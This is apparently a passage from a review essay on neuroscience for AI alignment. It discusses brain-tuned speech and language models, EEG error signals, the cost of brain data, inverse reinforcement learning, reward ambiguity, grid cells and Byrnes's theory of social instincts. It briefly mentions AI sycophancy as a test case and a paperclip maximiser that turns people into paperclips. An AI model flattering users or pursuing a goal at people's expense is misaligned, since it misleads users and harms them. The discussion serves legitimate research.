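Models can also be trained on brain recordings instead of human similarity judgements. Speech models already predict activity in the brain's language regions quite well, but mostly because they track the sounds of speech, whereas those regions also respond to meaning. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tested whether training speech models on brain activity would make them capture more of the meaning.

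The team used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of audio, from a storytelling programme. The scanner took an image about every two seconds. For each image, the speech model received the preceding 16 seconds of audio. An added layer averaged the model's output and predicted the activity of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, allowing for the delay in blood flow. Training adjusted this layer and most of the speech model to reduce the squared error. Because every brain has different voxels, the team trained a separate model for each listener, on 24 of the stories.

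The researchers brain-tuned three families of model (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes audio), each with about 90 million parameters. To measure how much a model relied on sound, they removed whatever could be predicted from features such as loudness at each pitch or the sequence of speech sounds, then checked how far the model's match with the brain fell. If the match fell from 0.4 to 0.1, sound would account for 75% of it. After brain-tuning, the models matched new recordings from the language regions better, and a smaller share of the match depended on sound. They also did better on several ordinary tasks, including speech recognition.

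The brain-tuning experiment had good controls. Some models were trained on shuffled brain scans, and others were trained to imitate a Whisper model almost nine times as large, which costs less than collecting scans. Brain-tuning beat both. Further training on the audio alone barely changed performance on the tasks.

It is less clear that the models gained an understanding of meaning. One of the two largest improvements was in identifying speech sounds, which seems to have little to do with meaning. Moussa's team point out that models tuned on the representations of text-only language models improved on the same two tasks, and text carries meaning without sound. But spelling is closely related to speech sounds, so this argument is suggestive at best.

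More scanning may bring larger gains. In the Courtois NeuroMod project, people watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends* in a scanner. Mineault and colleagues mention preliminary signs that audio models improve when trained on these recordings.

### Language models trained to mismatch the brain

If a closer match with the brain improves a model, a worse match might harm it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this by making language models worse at predicting brain activity. They used three fairly small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with a billion parameters. The fMRI data came from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time (1,211 brain images each) and six who had read 11 stories (4,028 brain images each).

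During training, each model kept predicting words in the text, which preserved its skill with language, while an added layer was trained to predict the brain scans from the model's representations. Gradient reversal flipped the corrections that this layer passed back to the model, so the layer got better at extracting information about the brain while the model's changes made that information harder to extract. The team scored the layer by the squared correlation between its predictions and the scans, since predictions that are consistently reversed still contain information.

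The control models went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no consistent information to hide. Merlin and Toneva then compared the two kinds of model on more than 200 datasets about grammar, meaning, reasoning and the structure of texts. For each dataset, a small classifier had to use the model's representations to answer questions such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical.

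The mismatched models did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama on both sets of scans, and just missed significance for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). For GPT-2 on the other stories, the training had removed too little of the match to give a consistent result. Averaged over all six combinations, the difference was significant overall but not within any single area of language.

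Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is important for linguistic competence, but there is a more mundane explanation for their result. Participants were reading in the scanner, so their brain activity reflected grammar and meaning. Removing everything in a model that predicts this activity also removes some of its information about grammar and meaning, so the model will do worse on tests of them. This would be true even if the scans contained nothing that a model couldn't learn from text. Merlin and Toneva tried to keep general ability equal by including only participants whose two models predicted words about equally well, but failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

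They also trained models to match the brain better. These brain-tuned models beat the control models in all six combinations, but the controls had gone through gradient reversal, which may have damaged them a little even with shuffled scans. The fairer comparison is with the original, untouched models, which the brain-tuned models significantly outperformed in four of the six combinations. The scans therefore probably helped, though not reliably.

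### Moral decisions and error signals

Neither experiment involved the kind of judgement that makes brain data attractive for safety, such as moral judgement. Mineault and colleagues know of one attempt that did, in which researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suspect that there was too little data.

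More data may help, but it will be hard to get. Researchers usually deal with noisy recordings by repeating the stimulus and averaging the responses, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of repeats. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, it takes 100 repeats to make them equal. A person can listen to the same story several times, but someone who sees the same moral dilemma for the hundredth time is remembering her answer. Researchers would instead need many different dilemmas that draw on the same moral considerations, and would have to decide in advance which ones do.

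EEG offers a simpler signal. When people notice a mistake, including one made by a machine, the voltage at the scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers can train a classifier to detect this change and apply a penalty in reinforcement learning whenever it appears, so that a person can correct a robot by watching it.

Using EEG to detect a robot's mistakes can produce many false alarms. If a robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions, and a detector responds to 80% of mistakes and 20% of correct actions, it will raise 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are real. If the robot learns only when two independent observers both trigger an alarm, the share rises to 64%, but this takes twice as many observers. Having observers press a button would be more accurate, unless their hands are busy or the mistake is over too quickly. EEG also registers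 only the mistakes that people notice, so it can't help them supervise a system whose errors are too subtle for them to see.

### Comparing the cost of brain data and behaviour

Mineault and colleagues think brain recordings would be worth collecting when they provide more information per dollar than behaviour does, or when they provide information that behaviour cannot.

The first depends on how quickly each method yields information, measured in bits, and on its hourly cost. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The table combines the rates that Mineault and colleagues collected with rough assumptions about hourly costs, which are $15 for a volunteer, $600 for a scanner and its staff, and $200 for implanted electrodes. The last figure covers staff and a $100,000 operation spread over 1,000 hours of recording.

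| Source | Bits per second | Assumed cost per hour | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | $15 | 9,400 |
| Overt behaviour in general | About 10 | $15 | 2,400 |
| Electrodes in the cortex | 6.6 to 13.3 | $200 | 120 to 240 |
| fMRI | Up to 7 | $600 | 42 |
| Functional ultrasound | 0.09 | $100 | 3 |

On these assumptions, behavioural data is at least ten times cheaper than any kind of brain recording, and fMRI would have to cost about $10 an hour to compete. Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves, has more room to improve because the decoding study covered a very small part of the brain. Its information rate would have to be about 115 times higher to reach 10 bits per second. A field of view thousands of times larger is possible in theory, but neighbouring regions carry overlapping information, so the rate would grow more slowly than the volume imaged.

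The figure for behaviour in general is far too generous for actual experiments, however. The people who judged Muttenthaler's new triplets made 330 choices in about 45 minutes and received £8.47, or about $11 at $1.30 to the pound. A choice among three options carries at most 1.58 bits. If answers match a person's underlying view only two-thirds of the time (a guess based on the 66.7% limit for THINGS), the standard formula for a noisy choice gives 0.33 bits:

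log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅙ ≈ 0.33

That comes to 110 bits per session, or 10 bits per dollar, which makes fMRI look four times as good as asking people.

But the two kinds of bits are not equally useful. Every bit in an odd-one-out answer concerns how people group objects. The fMRI figure comes from using scans to identify text a person heard, which the researchers already knew. At these prices, fMRI would beat the odd-one-out task only if about a quarter of the information in the scans concerned how the person groups objects. Nobody has measured that share, and it could easily be much smaller.

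At the same prices, 4.7 million judgements would cost about $157,000 in total, and the 51 hours of scans behind the brain-tuned speech models would cost about $31,000. A laboratory with the budget for a large behavioural study can therefore also afford to test whether scans add anything to it.

### What people cannot or will not say

The stronger case for brain recordings is that they could capture information that no amount of behavioural data reveals. Mineault and colleagues list motivation, intent, malice, sycophancy and judgements of trust, all of which may differ from what people say or do. If a person praises a reply that she privately thinks is wrong, the model is trained on a misleading rating, and collecting more of her ratings will not fix the problem.

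To decode such a state, researchers need recordings in which they already know it was present. They could ask volunteers to lie on some trials, but people who lie on instruction harm no one and don't fear being caught. A decoder trained on their recordings might learn to detect the effort of following instructions, then fail on someone who lies for personal gain. Experiments with real incentives to deceive would be better, if researchers had another way to find out who had deceived.

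Even if the decoder works, developers must decide whether to trust a person's rating or the recording of her brain when the two disagree. If she rates a reply as fair but the recording shows an immediate dislike of it, the dislike may be an honest reaction that she was too polite to report. It may also be a prejudice that she noticed and overruled. In that case her rating is the better guide to her values, and a model trained on her first reactions would learn the prejudice she had rejected.

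Brain recordings are useful here because they contain things that people haven't chosen to disclose, which also makes them a privacy risk. A volunteer who agrees to a study of moral judgement in 2026 cannot know what a decoder will be able to extract from the same files in 2036. The risk grows with the length of the recordings, and Mineault and colleagues recommend at least ten hours per person, and preferably hundreds, so a few people would each reveal a great deal. Removing their names may not make them anonymous, because patterns of brain activity differ between individuals. It is also hard to remove a person's data from a model already trained on it. Paid raters would be less free to refuse than volunteers if an employer made brain recording a condition of the job.

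### Do larger models become brain-like on their own?

Brain data and similarity judgements would be less useful if AI systems learned human-like representations of the world without them, and there is some evidence that they do. Ordinary language models predict human brain activity fairly well without being trained to. Vision models trained on large and varied image datasets, especially with captions, match human similarity judgements more closely than models trained only on ImageNet.

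General-purpose models have also come closer to human judgements. On the triplets with three broadly different categories, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the majority of people 55.0% of the time. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 61.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate for individual people. The small vision models agreed more often, 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, after training on the teacher's judgements. Both Gemini models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

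Larger models don't necessarily agree more with human similarity judgements. Muttenthaler's team compared three classifiers that differed only in size, with 22, 87 and 305 million parameters. On the THINGS triplets, the smallest agreed with people 39.3% of the time and the largest 34.8%, barely better than guessing. Perhaps a larger network has more capacity to learn whatever details separate 1,000 labels, whether or not those details matter to people. After training on the teacher's judgements, the order reversed, with the largest agreeing most often. The speech results also showed that a model can predict brain activity well by tracking the wrong features.

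The evidence fits the view that training data matter more than model size. Captions and ordinary text contain a lot of information about how people group things, so a model that learns from them needs less additional human data. This is probably why SigLIP2 gained so little. It also suggests that human data will be most useful where text is scarce or misleading.

### Whether a brain-like model is a safer one

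Human similarity judgements have made models more robust to unfamiliar pictures, and mouse recordings have helped classifiers resist random noise. Both are safety improvements if this kind of robustness counts as safety. Specification is the main reason to record people making moral and social decisions, but the only direct attempt to improve it showed no benefit. Brain-tuning made speech and language models more capable, which is not an improvement if a model pursues the wrong goal.

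Sycophancy would make a good test of training on brain recordings. Researchers could record people's brain activity while they read accurate and flattering replies, train one model on the recordings and another on shuffled copies, and then count how often each model agrees with a user who is wrong. The brain-tuned model might flatter less because it had learned to distinguish a reader's belief in a reply from their pleasure in it, or it might flatter more if pleasure at being praised is the easiest signal to detect in the recordings.

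## Inferring the reward functions of the brain

Training a model on brain recordings copies some of the brain's representations. Mineault and colleagues also consider copying the objectives that produced those representations. They follow Richards and colleagues (2019), who described any learning system, brain or machine, by its architecture, learning rule and loss function. Architectures and learning rules can depend heavily on whether a system runs on neurons or chips, but both kinds of system can have the same loss function.

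Designers might be able to examine the brain's objectives, reuse those that lead to safe conduct, and leave out drives towards aggression or power. Mineault and colleagues use the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns people into paperclips to do so. Many human drives are homeostatic, so the reward shrinks as a person satisfies the need. A thirsty person values the first glass of water far more than the fourth. An AI with a drive like this would gain less from each additional paperclip, although it might still take drastic steps to protect the supply it wanted.

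### Matching networks to neural activity

One way to look for the brain's objectives is to train several networks on different tasks, show them the stimuli that an animal saw, and check which network best predicts the activity of the recorded neurons. In the best-known success, networks trained to name objects in photographs developed representations that matched neurons along the visual pathway from V1 to IT.

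Networks trained on unlabeled pictures predict neurons in the visual system as well as networks trained to name objects, so a good match doesn't show that the visual system learns by naming objects. Similarly, a network that predicted the next word and a network that translated German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in people listening to English podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains had not been learning to translate German. Both tasks probably require a network to represent grammar and meaning, and the match with brain activity may reflect only that.

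This is an identifiability problem because several objectives fit the same recordings. Mineault and colleagues used Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural recordings, to assess how serious the problem is. Scores on most AI benchmarks rise quickly, but Brain-Score's visual scores on nine datasets had barely changed in six years. The researchers suggest three reasons: the networks in the ranking may be too alike, the scores may hardly distinguish one objective from another, and small changes in the scoring method can reorder the ranking. They recommend testing a wider range of objectives and choosing stimuli for which rival models predict different responses.

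Even fully inferring the objective behind V1 would do little for specification, because that objective concerns seeing, and a designer could not learn from it what people want.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells in the brain's entorhinal cortex fire when an animal stands at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. They help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Several teams reported that artificial neural networks trained on path integration also developed grid cells, which seemed to show that path integration was the objective behind them.

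In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained to track position develop units that resemble grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough score to count.

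The result depended on what a network was trained to output. Networks trained to output their coordinates did not develop grids. Grids appeared when the outputs imitated place cells, neurons that fire at particular spots, but only if each artificial place cell had a ring of suppressed activity around its spot. Real place cells have no such ring, and they vary in the size and number of spots they respond to. When Schaeffer and colleagues added this variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared. The team concluded that earlier researchers had, in effect, built the grid pattern into the training target.

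Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who designed some of the criticised networks, published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer's side replied twice. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the exchange in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*. They see the unrealistic ring as a serious problem, but they do not consider the need for precise settings fatal, because the brain could use those settings.

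They also argue that the field has largely come to agree that, when neurons are scarce and firing rates are limited, grid cells are the best code for both distinguishing many positions and supporting path integration. If the code doesn't have to support path integration, the best one is a set of cells that each fire at several irregular spots. This account relies on Dorrell's own model, but a later model by Schaeffer's group used the same kind of objective and also produced realistic grids. A remaining puzzle is that in networks of the standard design, units that respond in stripes do the path integration and the network can manage without its grid cells, so a network can reproduce the brain's cells without using them as the brain does.

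Grid cells are an unusually easy case because a rat has only tens of thousands of them, researchers know what they represent, and disrupting them impairs path integration. Even so, the argument over the objective behind them took about a decade. Researchers have no comparable starting point for inferring the objectives behind trust or fairness.

### Reading rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an animal's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given function. Researchers usually assume that the animal chooses better actions more often, and adjust the rewards until the observed choices become likely.

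*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) applies this to ten thirsty mice that explored a labyrinth of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. One end point supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so its value depended on when the mouse had last drunk. The model therefore recovers a separate reward map for each of several intentions and estimates when the mouse switches between them.

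Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, studied mice catching crickets and found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a hunt. In other mice, the inferred rewards changed as the animals learned a labyrinth with cues. In both cases, the models predicted actions held out of the training data.

Predicting behaviour well does not prove that the inferred rewards are the real ones. In *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two experts played a game in which every target was worth one point. The reward functions inferred from their play also contained information about their strategies and preferences. The paper therefore treats such functions simply as information about behaviour.

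### Different rewards that lead to the same choices

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a whole family of changes to a reward function that leave the best behaviour the same. Give every situation *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and add this to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose a mouse at a junction can turn right for a crumb worth 6, or turn left into a corridor and find water worth 10 one step later. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 4 at the junction, −10 in the corridor and 0 at both end points.

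| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left: enter the corridor | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 4 = −13 | −13 |
| Left: reach the water | 10 | 0 − (−10) = 10 | 20 |
| Right: reach the crumb | 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2 |

With the original rewards, going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 6. With the new rewards, left is worth −13 + 0.9 × 20 = 5 and right is worth 2. Both totals have fallen by 4, the value of Φ at the junction, so left is still better by 3. The value of Φ in the corridor, −10, cancels out because the mouse both enters and leaves it.

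The first reward function describes a mouse that likes water, and the second describes one that seems to dread corridors and crave water twice as much. A perfectly rational mouse would make the same choices under either function. This ambiguity is harmless if a designer copies the whole function, but Mineault and colleagues want to keep some rewards and discard others. If a designer using the second function thought the craving excessive and cut the reward for water from 20 to 10, going left would be worth −13 + 9 = −4, and the agent would turn right.

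Using the same reward function in a new maze can also cause problems. If researchers record the −13 as a penalty for turning left, and the new maze has water immediately to the left, the agent will incur the penalty without receiving the 20.

Observing behaviour in varied environments reduces this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards inferred from sufficiently different environments will transfer to new ones, even if researchers cannot fully determine those rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing the environments. In simulations, 20 demonstrations from mazes chosen by the method were as useful as 100 from mazes taken in turn. The method often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. If the demonstrator wandered evenly around such a maze,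 this implied that no place it could reach was more rewarding than the others.

### Separating preferences from planning errors

All of this assumes that the animal or person acts more or less rationally. A woman who smokes every day may prefer smoking to better health and act rationally on that preference, or she may prefer health but plan badly whenever a cigarette is within reach. She buys the same cigarettes either way, but an AI assistant should fetch them in the first case and help her quit in the second.

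*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that observing more behaviour cannot settle what a person wants. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a chess player who tries to win could make the same moves as one who wants to lose but always picks the move she considers worst for that goal, or one who wants nothing and moves by habit. All three accounts predict the same moves in every possible game, so watching the player in new situations does not help.

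Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only two minus signs to the program, so the explanation that the player wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to win. In another very simple explanation, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, which makes all her behaviour perfectly rational.

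A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect the price people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the realistic account is longer, and they label the claim a conjecture. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.

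People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or a mistake. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too, and designers cannot get them from observation alone.

### What neural data could add

The proof concerns behaviour, so recordings from inside the brain might help. Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal the prediction error δ, the reward is

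*r* = δ − γ*V*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*)

For the earlier mouse, which went from an odour worth 6 to a light worth 10 with an error of 3, this correctly gives a reward of 3 − 9 + 6 = 0. If researchers wrongly put the odour's value at 4, they calculate a reward of −2 and infer a punishment that never happened. This mistake has the form of Ng's added term, where Φ is how much the researchers underestimated each value. It would therefore leave the best behaviour unchanged if the values stayed fixed, but the values change as the mouse learns.

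Few studies have combined behaviour with neural data in this way. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the spontaneous behaviour of mice and then compared them with recorded dopamine. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. Dopamine seems to track reward prediction errors more than rewards, so a perfect match was unlikely, but a correlation this weak is not enough to decide between competing accounts of what an animal wants.

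Better recordings could rule out some of the strange accounts of what a brain wants. If they showed one circuit evaluating outcomes and another learning from the evaluation, the brain would not look like one that runs purely on habit and wants nothing. But the recordings would still fit the claim that every burst of dopamine is a punishment and that the brain seeks punishment. To rule that out, researchers need an assumption, such as that a signal counts as a reward if it makes an animal repeat what it just did. This is a much weaker assumption than that people plan rationally.

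The rule still gives a doubtful answer about the smoker. Nicotine triggers dopamine release, so by that rule she wants to smoke, but her wish to stop may be just as real. Recordings could reveal that two processes in her brain promote conflicting behaviors, and perhaps when each one determines what she does, but an assistant would still need a rule for choosing which to support.

### Comparing species and cell types

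Nobody defines a reward function for an animal, so evolution must have produced some kind of built-in preferences, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Researchers can look for these preferences directly by tracing which circuits send input to the brain's reward system and comparing them across species. If animals with very different lives share a circuit, it is more likely to be innate than learned.

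Recent atlases of the brain show that most of the genetic variety among cells lies below the cortex. This is consistent with the idea that the genome specifies many particular circuits there, and with AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view that innate drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers can use a list of cell types to decide where to look, but to find out what a circuit rewards, they have to record from it and switch it on and off while the animal behaves.

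Research on songbirds shows what a good account of a brain's reward function looks like. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note sounds better or worse than expected, and the cortical areas that store the tutor's song provide the comparison. Researchers have also begun to trace separate components of reward in fruit flies, and social needs in mice.

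Researchers know a good deal about food reward, partly because it is a target for obesity drugs, but much less about affection, parental care and recognition by others, which matter more for AI. Comparing species works best for drives that humans share with other mammals, as Sarma and Hay proposed. It cannot reveal drives that only humans have, which may include some of the motives behind fairness or promise-keeping.

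### From a reward function to values

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and wrote down the brain's innate reward function exactly, they could not read a person's values from it. Two songbirds with identical reward circuits will prefer different songs if they grow up with different tutors. People learn to value money, probably because it has repeatedly led to food and other things with innate value. How innate rewards give rise to abstract values is an open question, according to Mineault and colleagues.

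The learner matters as well as its experience. Schaeffer and colleagues found one combination of settings that produced good grid cells, but two more networks with the same settings and different random starting points did not produce them. They point out that an objective can have several good solutions, and that a brain and an artificial network may settle on different ones. A difference in values might not show until the learner faced a choice that never came up in training, as when the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

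Before anyone has the complete reward function, designers could study whether agents trained on the same reward function come to value the same things. They could train many agents on a partial reward function, such as a reward for another agent's relief from distress, while varying the agents' starting points and early companions. They could then let each agent make the signs of distress disappear without helping, for instance by walking away. If some agents helped and others left, the reward function alone would not have determined their values, and the designers could look for the experiences that made the difference.

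## Innate drives, empathy and cooperation as models for AI motivation

An agent can earn a reward for relieving someone's distress only if some part of it can detect that distress. Programmers would have to write that part for an AI system, but the human genome somehow provides it in people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has been trying since 2019 to explain how the genome does this. He thinks somebody may one day use learning algorithms like the brain's to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can invent technologies or run companies. If so, its designers will need to know which rewards make a learner care about people.

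### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Two subsystems*, a post in Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and layout are innate, but its connection strengths start out random, so its outputs are useless at first. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which control reactions such as goosebumps and supply the rewards that train the learning subsystem. On this view, squirrels and people learn different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts or gaining status.

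Each subsystem processes sensory input in its own way. Mice have an innate brainstem circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex may learn to recognise the same shape, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, so it cannot connect them to the brainstem circuit.

Suppose a hungry woman remembers some leftover soup. Byrnes's model describes what happens in five steps:

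1. Her cortex produces a thought, "I'll heat up the soup."
2. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, assess it. Each predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the taste of salt or the release of a stress hormone. One predicts how good the thought is overall.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information, including how hungry she is, and issue a final verdict.
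4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and begins to control her muscles. If it is bad, the thought disappears and her cortex produces another.
5. The soup turns out to have gone off, and she feels sick. The predictors adjust, so the same thought will score worse next time.

The third step lets innate circuits override what the brain has learned. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats kept away from it. When the researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went straight to the lever, before tasting the water again. If they had learned only that the lever was bad, they would have needed new experience to change their behaviour. They seem to have combined a learned prediction of salt with an innate response to needing it.

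### How sharp the division is

Byrnes claims that both subsystems in his model are ancient and grew more elaborate together. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement, in which smells reach one structure that learns and another that handles innate responses. The model resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptile's. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers.

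Evidence from monkeys on whether the cortex learns from scratch is mixed. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised macaques that never saw a face, and the animals did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, which is consistent with the cortex learning its categories. But Arcaro and Livingstone also found that the visual areas of newborn macaques are already laid out as orderly maps of the visual field, so the cortex has considerable structure at birth. Byrnes can accept these maps as part of the innate layout, but the more he counts as innate, the less "learning from scratch" rules out.

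The amygdala is harder to classify. Byrnes puts it on the learning side, but Cory Root and colleagues (2014) weakened mice's innate avoidance of a predator's smell by silencing one part of it, which suggests that it also carries hardwired responses. Learning also happens on the other side. When people wear magnifying glasses, the reflex that steadies their gaze adapts within days, and some of that change takes place in the brainstem.

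The anatomical border is therefore probably messier than Byrnes draws it. His argument about motivation can still hold, because it only needs some innate circuits, wherever they lie, to supply the training signals for the rest. It also assumes that the brain does reinforcement learning, and in the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute this, partly because they define the term differently. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls his model a "remarkable synthesis", but its author was already sympathetic to the idea, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

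### What the genome cannot point to

The genome cannot easily specify rewards that depend on learned concepts. Sugar on the tongue always activates the same nerves, so the genome can connect those nerves to a reward. But a person might learn that a friend is sad from a face, a text message or an unusually short phone call, and the neurons that represent this concept in the cortex will differ from person to person.

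Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, that the genome can hardwire simple reflexes and rewards, but that complex values must develop from those through learning. To hardwire a fear of death, for example, the genome would have to specify where the concept of death will form in a brain that has not yet learned it. Researchers struggle to find a given concept in a trained neural network even when they can inspect every connection, and the genome has no such access to the brain.

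He and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory. When a baby tastes juice, an innate reward for sugar strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to it. After many repetitions, the child learns to seek juice in familiar situations. Adult values, on their account, are large collections of such learned tendencies.

Turner's argument is convincing about direct specification, but it does not rule out indirect methods. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, so the genome can produce attachment to her without containing any description of her. It remains an open question whether general rewards such as food and warmth are enough to produce kindness, or whether people also have innate circuits for social feelings. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes lists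 shard theory among the explanations of human decency that he finds unsatisfying. Food and warmth alone could teach a child to charm people for what they provide just as easily as they could teach kindness.

### Byrnes's proposed circuit

Byrnes published his own answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in 2024, and posted a third version of the preprint in May 2026. His answer has four ingredients, illustrated here by an example in which Mina gets a message that her friend Leo has failed an exam.

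The first ingredient is a set of crude innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. They all switch on the same signal in the steering subsystem, which roughly means "thinking about a person". The second is a predictor that learns which thoughts go with this signal. Mina has often thought about Leo while looking at him, so the message now switches on the signal even though he is not there.

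The third ingredient is control over attention and learning. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the brain should not learn to fear the singer. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider and lets the predictor learn only then.

The fourth ingredient uses the same kind of control in reverse. For a fraction of a second, the person signal makes Mina's cortex stop attending to her own body. The part of her cortex that represents bodily feelings then shifts to match the rest of her thoughts, which are about Leo, so it represents misery. A predictor that learned from Mina's own feelings classifies this as displeasure. The steering subsystem now has two simple signals, "thinking about a person" and "displeasure", and can treat the combination as "that person is unhappy" without access to the concept of an exam.

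A further signal marks the other person as friend or enemy, and the strength of Mina's arousal marks how much the encounter matters to her. Byrnes gives no equation, but a toy version would multiply three numbers:

reward = friendship × the other's feeling × importance

If Leo's feeling is −4, friendship is +1 and importance is 0.5, Mina gets a reward of −2. Cheering him up until his feeling is −1 raises her reward to −0.5, so she has a reason to help. If he were an enemy with a friendship value of −1, the same misery would give her a spiteful reward of +2. The same circuit produces both compassion and cruelty, as with the woman who paid 8 dollars for her own group and 2 for outsiders. In this model, though, the sign of the friendship value is a separate part that an engineer could leave out.

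Byrnes also derives the wish for approval from this circuit. The circuit responds most strongly when somebody turns to look at Mina or calls her name, and at those moments that person is thinking about her. So she learns to want people to feel good about her in particular. Byrnes later named the two results Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

The theory makes the testable prediction that innate social reactions should depend only on what someone else seems to feel, and never directly on what that person sees or believes. This is because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for objects such as saxophones. The theory also predicts that if researchers traced the connections from an innate face detector, one of its targets should be the person signal.

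Nobody has found that signal yet, and Byrnes says his confidence falls from the first ingredient to the last. He cites rats that free trapped companions as evidence that flexible helping is evolutionarily old. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found in those experiments that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats that had grown up with the other strain freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. These results fit a friendship signal that depends on experience, but they do not support the more unusual fourth ingredient, since, as Byrnes points out, rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

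### What psychopathy shows about drives

Byrnes offers "high-functioning sociopaths" as an example of people who have intelligence without social drives, which suggests that the two are separate. He has known a couple of them well, and says they can make elaborate plans and explain what honour requires, but are not moved by it. He infers that AGI does not need social instincts, so developers who want the shortest route to it will leave them out.

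Two acquaintances are weak evidence, but research on psychopathy points partly the same way. Clinicians assess psychopathy by looking for lack of remorse, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsiveness. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort actions into those that would be wrong even without a rule against them and those that were wrong only by convention. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, so they seem to know the difference. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and others to genes. Those genes could act through a missing drive for sympathy, but they could also act through fearlessness or attention.

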